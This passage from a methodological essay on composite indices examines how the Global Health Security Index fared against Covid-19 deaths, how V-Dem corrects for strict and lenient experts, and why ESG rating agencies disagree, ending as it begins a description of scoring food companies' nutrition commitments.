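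Cameron and colleagues write only that the weights rest on input and discussions at the 2019 meeting, so it is unclear how the members' opinions became the published figures. They give the weights to a tenth of a percentage point, but they don't give a rule for combining the members' views or report how far the members disagreed. Detection and rapid response each got 19.2%, and the risk environment got the least, 12.8%. The figure for detection could be one that everyone accepted or an average of views as far apart as 10% and 30%.

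The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the report's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. The table shows the top six, with their scores recalculated under equal weights and their ranks on the risk environment alone.

| Country | Published score | Score with equal weights | Rank on risk environment |
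|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 83.1 | 19 (tied) |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 77.2 | 26 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 | 75.3 | 12 |
| Australia | 75.5 | 75.3 | 18 |
| Canada | 75.3 | 75.4 | 10 |
| Thailand | 73.2 | 72.2 | 93 |

Unlike in HANCI, the experts' weights had little effect on the scores of the top-ranked countries. With equal weights, no top-ten country's score would have changed by more than about one point, so the weights do not explain any error in how the index rated the United States and the United Kingdom.

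### The early tests

The pandemic seemed to reverse the ranking. New Zealand, tied for 35th, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, had far fewer Covid-19 deaths per person in 2020 than the two top-ranked countries.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, first looked at how quickly countries had detected the virus. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. Countries with higher index scores tended to detect the virus somewhat earlier (a correlation of −0.32), but detection time was much more strongly correlated with the risk of infected travellers arriving from China (−0.61). Once the researchers allowed for that risk, index scores added almost nothing to the explanation of detection times.

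They then compared the scores with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths (correlation 0.31). This relationship disappeared when the researchers allowed for other differences between countries, especially the age of their populations. Each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 and over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

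Haider and colleagues ran the same tests on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment of countries' preparedness under the World Health Organization (WHO). It did no better than the GHS Index, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82. Two indices can agree because they share a fault, although index builders often cite agreement with another index as evidence of quality.

Other researchers reached similar results. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict OECD countries' responses to the pandemic (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*). According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons of the scores with the scale of the epidemic found that the index had failed.

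### How the choice of outcome reverses the result

Reported deaths are a poor measure for testing this index because the index rewards laboratories and disease surveillance. Countries that test widely and record causes of death report a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that countries with weak systems commonly undercounted deaths by factors of 50 to 100. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

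To get round the undercounting, Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 minus the number expected in normal times. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of Covid-19 deaths it would have had at American death rates:

$$R = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i \, p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of people in age group $i$ and $u_i$ is the American Covid-19 death rate for that group. Suppose a young country and an old one each had 10,000 excess deaths, and American rates would have produced 5,000 deaths in the young country and 20,000 in the old one. Their ratios are then 2 and 0.5, so the young country did four times as badly after accounting for age.

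Across 183 countries, the index's correlation with excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. With income per person held constant, a score five points higher was associated with an excess-death ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrects first for undercounting and then for age, holding income constant. In the 300 days after a country's first case, each 10% increase on the index was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After the correction for undercounting, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after the age adjustment, with 10% fewer. All three estimates are very uncertain, and even the last is only borderline statistically significant.

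The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look*, compared the scores of the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom with their death rates at different dates. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Countries with high scores tended to have their epidemics earlier, so in the summer of 2020 countries were being compared at different stages of their epidemics.

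Geography also obscured the relation between index scores and deaths. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index: Useful for guiding pandemic preparedness*, report on a 2025 study that separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories. The islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere. Among the islands, scores were unrelated to excess deaths, probably because islands could close their borders. Elsewhere, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths after adjustments for age, income and corruption. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score ten points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000.

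The later studies are more convincing than the early ones because they remove known errors, but the link between higher index scores and fewer deaths is still uncertain. Ledesma and colleagues found it with excess-death estimates from one research institute but not with those from the WHO or *The Economist*. They note that the other two rely more on reported deaths, which may well explain the difference, but the result still depends on one model. Four of the eight researchers had also led the index or sat on its panel, and their main analysis used scores from 2021, when the pandemic was already under way. Boyd and colleagues avoided the timing problem by using the 2019 scores.

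Income is harder to separate from preparedness. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but there was hardly any relation afterwards. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relation was not statistically significant in most years. This could be because relations are harder to detect in smaller groups, but we would also expect it if the index partly measured wealth.

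### The dimensions that tracked deaths

Ledesma and colleagues also give a correlation for each dimension. The next table shows these beside the weights the experts chose in 2019. A negative correlation means that higher scores went with fewer deaths.

| Dimension | Experts' weight, 2019 | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | −0.32 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | −0.25 |
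| Rapid response | 19.2% | −0.34 |
| Health system | 16.7% | −0.29 |
| International norms | 15.8% | −0.21 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | −0.59 |
| Whole index | 100% | −0.39 |

The experts gave the least weight to the risk environment, the dimension that turned out to correlate most strongly with deaths. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, stronger than that of the whole 171-question index. The risk environment also had the strongest relation with deaths when the researchers held income constant.

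International norms, the dimension closest to commitment, had the weakest correlation of the six. Boyd and colleagues also found that it was the only dimension with no relation to excess deaths outside the islands. Countries that had undergone and published international assessments of their preparedness had slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.17), but the researchers tested so many indicators that this could be chance. Signing agreements may still help in ways one pandemic could not reveal, but these results are no reason to treat a government's promises as a sign that its people will be safer.

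The correlations don't show which capacities saved lives. Biosecurity, which includes vetting staff at laboratories that hold dangerous germs, had a correlation of −0.28, compared with only −0.11 for the number and training of epidemiologists. Vetting laboratory staff is very unlikely to have saved Covid-19 patients, so the likelier explanation is that well-run states both vet staff and limit deaths. The same explanation could apply to much of the index.

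### The charge of favouring rich countries

Before most of these studies, Razavi, Erondu and Okereke argued in *The Global Health Security Index: what value does it add?* (2020) that the indicators favoured the priorities of rich countries. A poor country with much endemic disease may be right to spend its money on that rather than on biosafety, but it gets a lower score for doing so. It also loses points if its plans exist but are not online. Urbanisation lowers a country's score too, although a health ministry cannot control it and the index does not measure how well the country copes with it. Razavi and colleagues advised against comparing countries at all and suggested following each country's score over time.

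The 60 high-income countries averaged 51.9 points in 2019, and the other 135 averaged about 35. That gap could reflect real differences in capacity. The publishers replied that the scores correlate only weakly with income, but the correlation with income per person was 0.45, which is not very weak. Their answer on biosafety and biosecurity was better, because each carried only about 2.6% of the total weight. The objection about unpublished plans is harder to answer, because governments could correct a score only with published evidence. Of the 16 governments that replied in 2019, 12 were from high-income countries.

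Nine of the panel's 21 members worked in low- and middle-income countries, including Uganda, Liberia and Pakistan, so the panel was less one-sided than this criticism might suggest. But organisations from rich countries ran the project and chose the members. All of the members were officials, academics or staff of foundations, companies and international bodies, and none represented the communities that outbreaks hit.

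When critics said the scores had failed to predict deaths, the publishers replied that the scores were never meant to. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) describes the index as a measure of existing capacities, and says the results these produce in a crisis depend on political decisions, the type of disease and chance. This is a fair description of what happened in the United States, which had excellent laboratories but a poorly coordinated response. Some of the weakness was already visible in the 2019 data, where the country ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government, but high scores on other measures offset both in the overall score.

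However, if capacity saves lives only when leaders use it, as this reply holds, then a reader who wants to know which countries are safe needs a measure of practice, and the index offers little of that. The publishers have also been inconsistent, counting favourable results as support for the index without counting unfavourable ones against it. When the 2023 study found a protective relation, NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* presented it as a correction of the earlier findings.

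### The 2021 edition and the Africa index

For the second edition, in December 2021, the publishers dropped the experts' weights and gave each dimension a sixth of the total. Economist Impact explained that the pandemic was changing expert opinion about what matters, and that without certain knowledge, all factors should have equal weight. It added that the health system and the risk environment had proved very important and had previously had less weight. This was true of the risk environment, which rose from 12.8% to 16.7%, but the health system already had 16.7%. Users can still apply the experts' weights, or their own, in a spreadsheet.

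The new edition had 171 questions, including some on contact tracing, which the first had left out. Many yes-or-no questions gained a middle score for countries whose plans covered only one disease, usually Covid-19. The researchers re-scored the 2019 data to make the two editions comparable. They again asked every government to check its results, and 19 replied. *Monkeypox Outbreak in Peru* reports that the United States still came first, with 75.9 points against an average of 38.9.

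The 2021 edition is still the latest global one, but a version for 54 African countries followed in 2026. African public health leaders recommended creating it, according to the GHS Index website. GHS Index's *About the AHS Index* says that a reference group of African experts guided the project and that new indicators reflect African priorities. This answers part of the criticism by Razavi and colleagues, since experts from the rated region now help decide what a good score means. The African version still relies on public data, which the researchers collected between June 2025 and January 2026, so the scores may miss some effects of recent cuts in foreign aid.

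### Testing an index against a rare event

Researchers could compare Covid-19 outcomes in nearly 200 countries, but all of them faced the same virus at about the same time, so the results apply mainly to similar diseases. A virus that killed mostly children would have hit countries with young populations hardest, and different capacities might have mattered. The index is also meant to cover laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and researchers can learn very little about those from Covid-19 deaths.

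The studies also show how much freedom researchers have once the event is over. They could use reported or excess deaths, choose among three sets of excess-death estimates, set the end date in 2020 or 2021, and decide whether to adjust for age and income and whether to separate the islands. There are good reasons for most of these choices, but both critics and defenders of the index made them after seeing the death counts. A publisher could prevent much of the argument by stating in advance which outcome, measured when and with what adjustments, would count against the index. This would be just as useful for an index of AI developers, whose worst possible accidents have not happened.

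Revising an index after a disaster makes it harder to test. A fair test of the 2021 edition has to wait for another pandemic, because its questions and weights were chosen in light of Covid-19. A good match with Covid-19 deaths is therefore weaker evidence for the 2021 edition than for the 2019 edition.

More frequent events can fill some of the gap. Using data from before the pandemic, Boyd and colleagues report that a score ten points higher on the index was associated with a 4.8% lower share of deaths from communicable diseases. Such deaths happen every year, so researchers can repeat the test, although it reflects everyday healthcare more than emergency response. Simulated outbreaks are closer to real emergencies because they require officials to use the capacity they have. For 85% of countries, Cameron and colleagues found no evidence of a simulation completed with the WHO in the previous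 year.

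## Democracy: how V-Dem corrects for strict and lenient experts

HANCI's expert survey could not show whether a government scored higher because it was more committed or because its panel was more lenient. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has the same problem on a much larger scale. More than 5,000 experts have scored aspects of democracy for it, and most score only one country. V-Dem mainly measures practice, but its remedies could also be used for commitment scores.

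V-Dem covers 182 countries, in most cases from 1900 to 2025. Research assistants record facts such as who has the right to vote, and experts answer the questions that call for judgement. One question asks how free people are from political killings by the state. The answers run from 0 (systematic killings that top leaders typically approve of) to 4 (no killings). A 2 means that killings happen "occasionally" and a 3 means "a few isolated cases", so two experts who know the same facts can choose different numbers.

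### How reviewers distort scores

Severity is a reviewer's tendency to grade low or high, whatever the case. V-Dem's *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one personal characteristic is consistently associated with experts' scores, which is whether they come from the country they are rating. Experts from a country judge it more harshly than outsiders do.

Differences in reviewers' strictness distort comparisons most when the reviewers grade different countries. Suppose country P deserves 2.0 and country Q deserves 2.5. If P's reviewer grades everything a point too high and Q's reviewer grades everything a point too low, P gets 3.0 and Q gets 1.5, so P wrongly ranks above Q.

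| | Deserved score | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If the lenient reviewer sees only P and the strict one sees only Q, P gets 3.0 and Q gets 1.5, so the better country finishes 1.5 points behind. If both reviewers grade both countries, the averages are exactly right, but only because the two errors cancel. If the lenient reviewer had been 1.5 points too high, both averages would have been 0.25 too high, but Q would still have led by half a point. Having reviewers grade the same countries therefore keeps the comparison accurate even when the scores themselves are too high or too low.

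Reviewers can also differ in how they use particular points on the scale. One may demand a spotless record for a 4 but give 1s as readily as anyone else, so adding a constant to all of that reviewer's scores would not correct them. Reviewers with the same standards can also differ in reliability. One may make much larger random errors than another, through carelessness or poor information, but a plain average counts both equally.

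A halo effect occurs when a reviewer's overall impression influences their answers to separate questions. An expert who admires a government may score its courts and its press highly without looking closely at either. Researchers who study company ratings call a similar pattern the rater effect. Halo effects make dimensions look more correlated than they are, which can make a ranking seem robust to changes in the weights.

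Drift is a change in a reviewer's standards over time. If reviewers become stricter, scores fall even when the countries they grade have not changed.

### Cases that experts share

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question in every country. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents, and V-Dem rejects people with close ties to parties or senior officials. The experts work alone, and V-Dem keeps their names secret because some live under repressive governments.

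Five experts are enough to show disagreement within a country, but not whether their panel is stricter than another country's. The AI Safety Index covers so few AI developers that every reviewer could grade them all, but few people know enough to score even three or four countries. V-Dem therefore relies on the minority of experts who score more than one. Between 600 and 700 experts have scored at least one extra country over a long period.

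Another 350 or so experts scored several countries for a single date, usually 1 January 2012. They sometimes rated a country quite differently from its regular experts, which made its scores jump for that one year. V-Dem now uses their answers only to compare the experts' standards, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*.

Since 2015, V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. They require no knowledge of any real country, so all experts can score them. Suppose the lenient and the strict reviewer have never graded the same country, but both read the same vignette. The lenient reviewer gives it 3.5 and the strict one gives it 1.5. They are two points apart, so if we split the difference, the lenient reviewer's grade for P drops from 3.0 to 2.0 and the strict reviewer's grade for Q rises from 1.5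 to 2.5.

This gives the right answer only because the truth happens to lie halfway between the two reviewers. A vignette shows how far apart the reviewers are, but somebody still has to decide what score the vignette deserves. V-Dem's researchers try to write vignettes that fall near the boundary between two answers, where differences in standards are easiest to see.

The first batch, in 2015 and 2016, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and V-Dem has since written them for nearly every question. Scoring them is voluntary for most experts, who typically see vignettes for a random fifth of their questions. Some vignettes work badly because experts can't even agree on which imaginary country is better. In 2018, V-Dem replaced about 20% of them for that reason.

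### What the statistical model does

V-Dem then uses an item response model to combine the scores. The method comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here it separates the state of a country from the standards of the experts who rate it.

The model treats each score as the result of two steps. The expert first forms an impression of the country, which equals its true level plus a random error. The expert then turns that impression into a score from 0 to 4, using personal thresholds for where each score begins and ends. The probability that an expert gives score $k$ is

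$$P(k) = F\left(\frac{\tau_k - z}{\sigma}\right) - F\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - z}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the country's true level, $\tau_{k-1}$ and $\tau_k$ are the expert's lower and upper thresholds for that score, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the expert's errors. $F$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose a country's true level is 1 and two experts both have typical errors of 0.5. The strict expert gives a 4 only if they perceive a level above 1.5, while the lenient one does so above 0.5. The strict expert has a 16% chance of giving a 4, and the lenient one has an 84% chance. A 3 from the strict expert and a 4 from the lenient one may therefore express the same opinion, and the model can treat them that way. If their typical errors were 2, the chances would be 40% and 60%, so either expert's score would be much less informative.

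The model estimates the true levels, the thresholds and the errors together, from the pattern of agreement between experts. It gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. Marquardt and Pemstein, in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (2018), argued for such models because a plain average can be inaccurate when experts differ in expertise and in how they read the scale. Because the model estimates reliability largely from agreement, an expert who sees something the others have missed will look unreliable and lose influence.

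The model also needs a starting estimate for each country, and the usual choice, the middle of the scale, worked badly. All the experts agreed that there were no political killings in the Netherlands in 2013 and 2014, yet the model lowered the country's score for those years. Pemstein and colleagues therefore start from the experts' average, weighted by their stated confidence, and let the model adjust it where the data justify a change. Where few experts have scored other countries or vignettes, the result stays close to an ordinary average, and any error caused by strict or lenient experts largely remains.

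V-Dem publishes a range for each score that, under its model, has a 68% probability of containing the true level. The range widens when there are few experts or when they disagree. V-Dem advises that if the ranges for two scores do not overlap, measurement error does not explain the difference. This is a little generous, because for two independent scores with equally wide ranges, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. Pemstein and colleagues call the test a reasonable rule of thumb and recommend using the full set of estimates to calculate how likely a change is.

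The model does little to correct halo effects, because it handles one question at a time and largely assumes that experts have no systematic biases beyond their thresholds. V-Dem mainly protects against them by asking narrow questions, such as how much violence there was at an election, and using a formula to combine the answers into index scores. This should leave less room for a general impression to affect the scores, but an expert who answers twenty questions about a government they dislike could still mark it down on every one.

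### When all the experts change together

V-Dem has found that standards differ between generations of experts. Those who score the nineteenth century tend to be more generous, probably because they compare a country with others of its time. They also score about 20 years of the following period, usually 1900 to 1920, so that V-Dem can measure the difference and correct for it. Experts who joined later and scored only recent decades may also have had different standards. Since 2020, new recruits have therefore also scored a few earlier years, such as 1900, 1925 and 1950.

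These corrections depend on comparing one group of experts with another. If all of a country's experts become stricter in the same years, the model would probably fail to correct for it, as V-Dem researchers acknowledge in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024). The score would fall as if the country had become less democratic.

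The political scientists Little and Meng (2024) argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that this may have happened. V-Dem's average scores declined in the decade to 2021, as did those of Freedom House, an American organisation that also relies on experts. News coverage of threats to democracy grew over the same period. If the coverage made experts everywhere gloomier, the change in the average score would equal the real change in democracy plus the change in the experts' mood.

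To separate the two, Little and Meng collected indicators that need little judgement:

- Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s.
- The winners' average share of votes or seats has, if anything, gone down.
- From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached their term limit 234 times and made 60 serious attempts to evade it, with no clear trend.
- The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

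Little and Meng combined twelve such indicators, leaving out the figures on journalists, into an index that kept rising slowly after 2000 while the experts' scores fell. They concluded that the evidence did not justify claims of a major global decline. They could not rule out that leaders were undermining democracy in subtle ways that only experts would notice. But they argued that leaders do such things to stay in power, so ruling parties should be winning more often, and they are not. This is a good argument, but unpopular leaders might have lost even more often if they had left the press and the courts alone. Little and Meng raised a version of this possibility themselves and knew of no evidence for it.

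### The replies and the tests

Knutsen and colleagues replied that the twelve indicators are a poor measure of democracy. China gets a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The index has only four indicators for China, and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned that their index was meant for global trends and not for single countries, but some of the faults affect the trend as well. Countries that are only moderately democratic get top marks on most of the indicators, so they can become considerably less democratic without losing points. Data are also missing more often for countries whose V-Dem scores are falling, which biases the average against finding a decline.

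The reply also questioned whether objective indicators are safer. Everyone applying a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name contains "democratic" would get the same answer, but the rule would wrongly classify North Korea as a democracy. In the election dataset that supplied several of the twelve indicators, two people working separately agreed in 83% of cases on average.

Knutsen and colleagues then tested whether V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic. If all experts had become stricter, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. The researchers used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which combines the right to vote, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Between 2012 and 2022, the index clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11, with no clear change in more than 100. Year-to-year changes have also become, if anything,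 less alike across countries. Both results are evidence against a large shift in everyone's standards. A small shift could have gone unnoticed because it would have stayed within most countries' ranges of uncertainty.

Another test used the fact that experts can revise their old scores when they add a new year. The researchers reasoned that experts who had grown gloomier would see their earlier scores as too kind and lower them. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed an earlier score on any of 23 questions in 2019 or later, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because experts who had become stricter but did not revise their old scores would have passed the test, and their scores would show a decline that never happened.

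Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, compared experts' forecasts of damaging events with what happened. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that experts who had answered only one or two of the group's surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate. A panel with high turnover might therefore be more pessimistic than a stable one. But forecasting differs from scoring, and Bright Line Watch does not treat the result as a direct test of Little and Meng's claim.

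*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had two AI models answer V-Dem's questions. Their answers matched the experts' for many countries. Where they differed, the errors were consistent, and some models were too pessimistic while others were too generous. Replacing the experts with AI models would therefore not remove the problem of strict and lenient raters.

### How much democracy has declined

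The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Little and Meng wrote in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that everyone in the debate accepts that some countries are becoming less democratic. Most of the twelve indicators cover elections, and V-Dem's own questions about elections were among the least likely to show a clear fall. Clear falls were more common in its questions about censorship, freedom of expression and the repression of civil society, where there are few objective data to check the experts against.

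*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) used observable facts to predict what experts' scores should be. It found that the world's average level of democracy had stayed the same or fallen modestly, and that Freedom House's scores in particular did not fit the recent facts. Two of the four researchers, Gerring and Pemstein, had also signed the V-Dem reply, so this result came partly from V-Dem's side.

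The evidence therefore supports a real decline in a minority of countries and, at most, a modest one in the average country up to about 2022. More dramatic claims usually weight countries by population. In its report for 2022, V-Dem estimated that the level of democracy for the average world citizen had fallen back to that of 1986, but Little and Meng found that population-weighted trends depended heavily on how the largest countries, India and China, were scored. Nobody has shown that V-Dem's experts became gloomier. The published tests make a large shared shift unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, which would matter because the decline is modest.

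Having the same experts score the same vignettes every few years could provide a more direct test. The imaginary countries would stay the same, so if the scores fell, the experts' standards must have changed. The test could still miss some drift, because news about real governments may affect how experts judge those governments but not invented ones.

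## Companies: why ratings disagree, and whether promises match conduct

V-Dem's experts all answer the same questions on the same scales, but each agency that rates companies chooses its own indicators, gathers its own evidence and sets its own weights. Because several agencies rate the same companies, researchers can measure which of these choices causes the most disagreement.

The best-studied company ratings cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. They mix commitments, practices and outcomes, since an agency may score both a company's climate policy and its emissions. Investors use them to choose shares. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors holding over $100 trillion had signed a pledge to take ESG information into account.

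### Six agencies and 924 companies

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared how six agencies rated the same 924 companies in 2014. The agencies were KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The agencies agreed least on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social ratings and 0.53 for environmental ones. Some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth were below average at other agencies.

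Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, while each ESG agency has to decide for itself what a good record is. Who pays for the ratings doesn't explain the disagreement, since companies pay for their own credit ratings and may shop around for a flattering one, while investors pay for ESG ratings.

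### Scope, measurement and weights

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement between ratings into scope, measurement and weights. Scope is what an agency counts. One agency may include lobbying while another leaves it out. Measurement is how an agency judges what it counts. Two agencies may both rate labour practices, but one may use staff turnover and the other the number of lawsuits. Agencies can also give the same items different weights.

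To separate the three, the researchers obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 dimensions, such as water, corruption and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within each dimension. They did not know the agencies' exact formulas, so they used regression to find the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. The estimated formulas explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for every other agency.

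An invented company shows how the split works. Agencies X and Y score it on a scale where 0 is the average company.

| | Emissions | Labour | Lobbying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's score | 1.0 | 0.6 | not counted | 0.80 |
| X's weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| Y's score | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Y's weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

The two totals are 0.80 apart. Scope accounts for 0.25 of the gap, because only Y counts lobbying, which lowers its total by that amount. To isolate measurement, we give both agencies the same weights on the dimensions they share. We use the midpoints of their own weights, 0.5 for emissions and 0.375 for labour, which gives a gap of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.45. The remaining 0.10 comes from the difference in weights. Berg and colleagues did the same calculation for every company and every pair of agencies, but used regression to choose the shared weights.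 They then calculated how much each source contributed to the variance of the gaps.

The next table gives their averages and some of the most unusual pairs. The second row averages their published shares for the ten pairs without MSCI. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Agencies compared | Scope | Measurement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
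| Ten pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |

A negative share means that differences in weights partly offset the other differences. KLD's and MSCI's measurements differ little, probably because MSCI owns KLD and the two ratings use similar data.

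### Why the weights mattered so little

Most of the disagreement among the six agencies would remain even if they all adopted the same weights. Their weights do vary, with KLD giving the most to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, and Moody's giving the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

In HANCI, statistical weights moved Senegal from 21st place to 3rd, but every version of the index started from the same data, so only the weights and the formula could change the ranking. ESG agencies start with different scores, so a sensitivity analysis that only reweights one publisher's scores leaves out most of what makes two publishers disagree.

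The figure of 6% probably understates the role of weights a little. MSCI also scores how relevant each issue is to a company. Berg and colleagues count these scores as scope because no other agency has them, but they acknowledge that the scores work like weights. Leaving MSCI out raises the share for weights only to about 10%.

Leaving something out of a rating is much like giving it a weight of zero. Differences in scope and weights together account for 44% of the disagreement between ratings, and they reflect different views about what matters. Berg and colleagues consider this legitimate, because investors have different values too. They are more worried about the 56% that comes from measurement, where agencies disagree about how well a company is doing on the same dimension.

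The line between scope and measurement is also blurred, because some dimensions are broad. Sustainalytics has 21 indicators for supply chains and S&P Global has three, so the two agencies may be judging different aspects of a supply chain. When the researchers used 26 broader dimensions, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. Another method of calculation made scope as important as measurement. The share for weights stayed small in these checks, so that result is more secure than the exact split between scope and measurement.

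Some of the disagreement is hard to excuse. Whether the same person is a company's chair and chief executive is public record, but the scores from the two agencies that rated this had a correlation of only 0.59. The correlation was higher, at 0.92, for membership of the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on sustainability. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

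### When an overall opinion colours every score

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company highly on one dimension tended to score it highly on the others. They call this the rater effect, and it resembles the halo effect among V-Dem's experts.

They measured this effect by testing how well they could predict a company's scores on individual dimensions. The company's identity alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding which agency was rating it raised this to 38%. After the researchers allowed for each company's strengths and weaknesses on particular dimensions, adding the agency raised the figure from 47% to 62%. About 15% of the variation comes from how a particular agency sees a particular company. The effect is not explained by well-run companies doing well on many dimensions, because that would raise their scores at every agency.

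One possible cause is how agencies divide the work. If an analyst scores a few companies on every dimension, a good general impression of a company can raise all its scores. An agency could reduce this effect by having each analyst score one dimension for all companies. Another possible cause, which S&P Global described to the researchers, is that some agencies never give a good score to a company that leaves the relevant question blank. A company that ignores questionnaires would then do badly on many dimensions, regardless of analysts' impressions. The researchers could not determine which cause was more important.

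The rater effect may help explain why the weights mattered so little, since weights have less influence when scores are closely correlated. For S&P Global, a tenth of the dimensions accounted for 75% of the variation in its ratings. The effect also limits what investors can gain by averaging several agencies' scores, because averaging works best when errors are random.

### Later research on ESG ratings

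Rating agencies disagree more in some markets than in others. *Managing ESG Ratings Disagreement in Sustainable Portfolio Selection* (2023) found that agencies seemed to agree more about the American companies in the NASDAQ 100 than about the European ones in the EuroStoxx 50. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites research showing that a single agency's updates can also alter scores it has already published, so two researchers who download the same ratings at different times may get different results.

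*Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) describes the rating agencies MSCI, Sustainalytics and LSEG (the successor to Refinitiv) as still using competing methods. It also cites recent evidence that ESG funds become more likely to hold a company's shares when a mechanical change raises its rating, even though the company has done nothing different.

Berg and colleagues recommended that regulators harmonise what companies disclose, so that all agencies would start from the same reliable data. But more disclosure may not be enough to make ratings agree. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) summarises 2022 research that found agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, because they interpreted the results differently.

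Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that regulators should not impose a single rating method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure and companies would learn to manipulate it. They maintain that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about how ESG records relate to share returns. In a later article, also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to last because ESG has no single measurable outcome to check the ratings against.

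*Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* summarises research that also found more disagreement about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies, such as climate pledges. The 2014 ratings fit this pattern, with an average correlation between agencies' scores of 0.55 for environmental policy, compared with 0.38 for energy and 0.36 for water. Anyone who wants consistent scores therefore has a reason to rate promises, since two people who read the same policy can more easily agree on what it says. But those scores don't help much if the promises are unrelated to what companies do.

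### Scoring food companies' promises

Researchers have compared promises with conduct most directly in the food industry. INFORMAS, an international network of public health researchers, developed the Business Impact Assessment on Obesity and population-level nutrition (BIA-Obesity), which scores companies' nutrition commitments for how specific, comprehensive and transparent they are. For example, a dated target for cutting salt across all products is more specific than a general wish to sell healthier food.

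BIA-Obesity has six dimensions:

- corporate nutrition strategy
- product formulation, such as cutting salt, sugar and fat
- nutrition labelling
- product and brand promotion, especially to children
- product accessibility, meaning the price and availability of healthy food
- relationships with other organisations, such as research groups that the company funds

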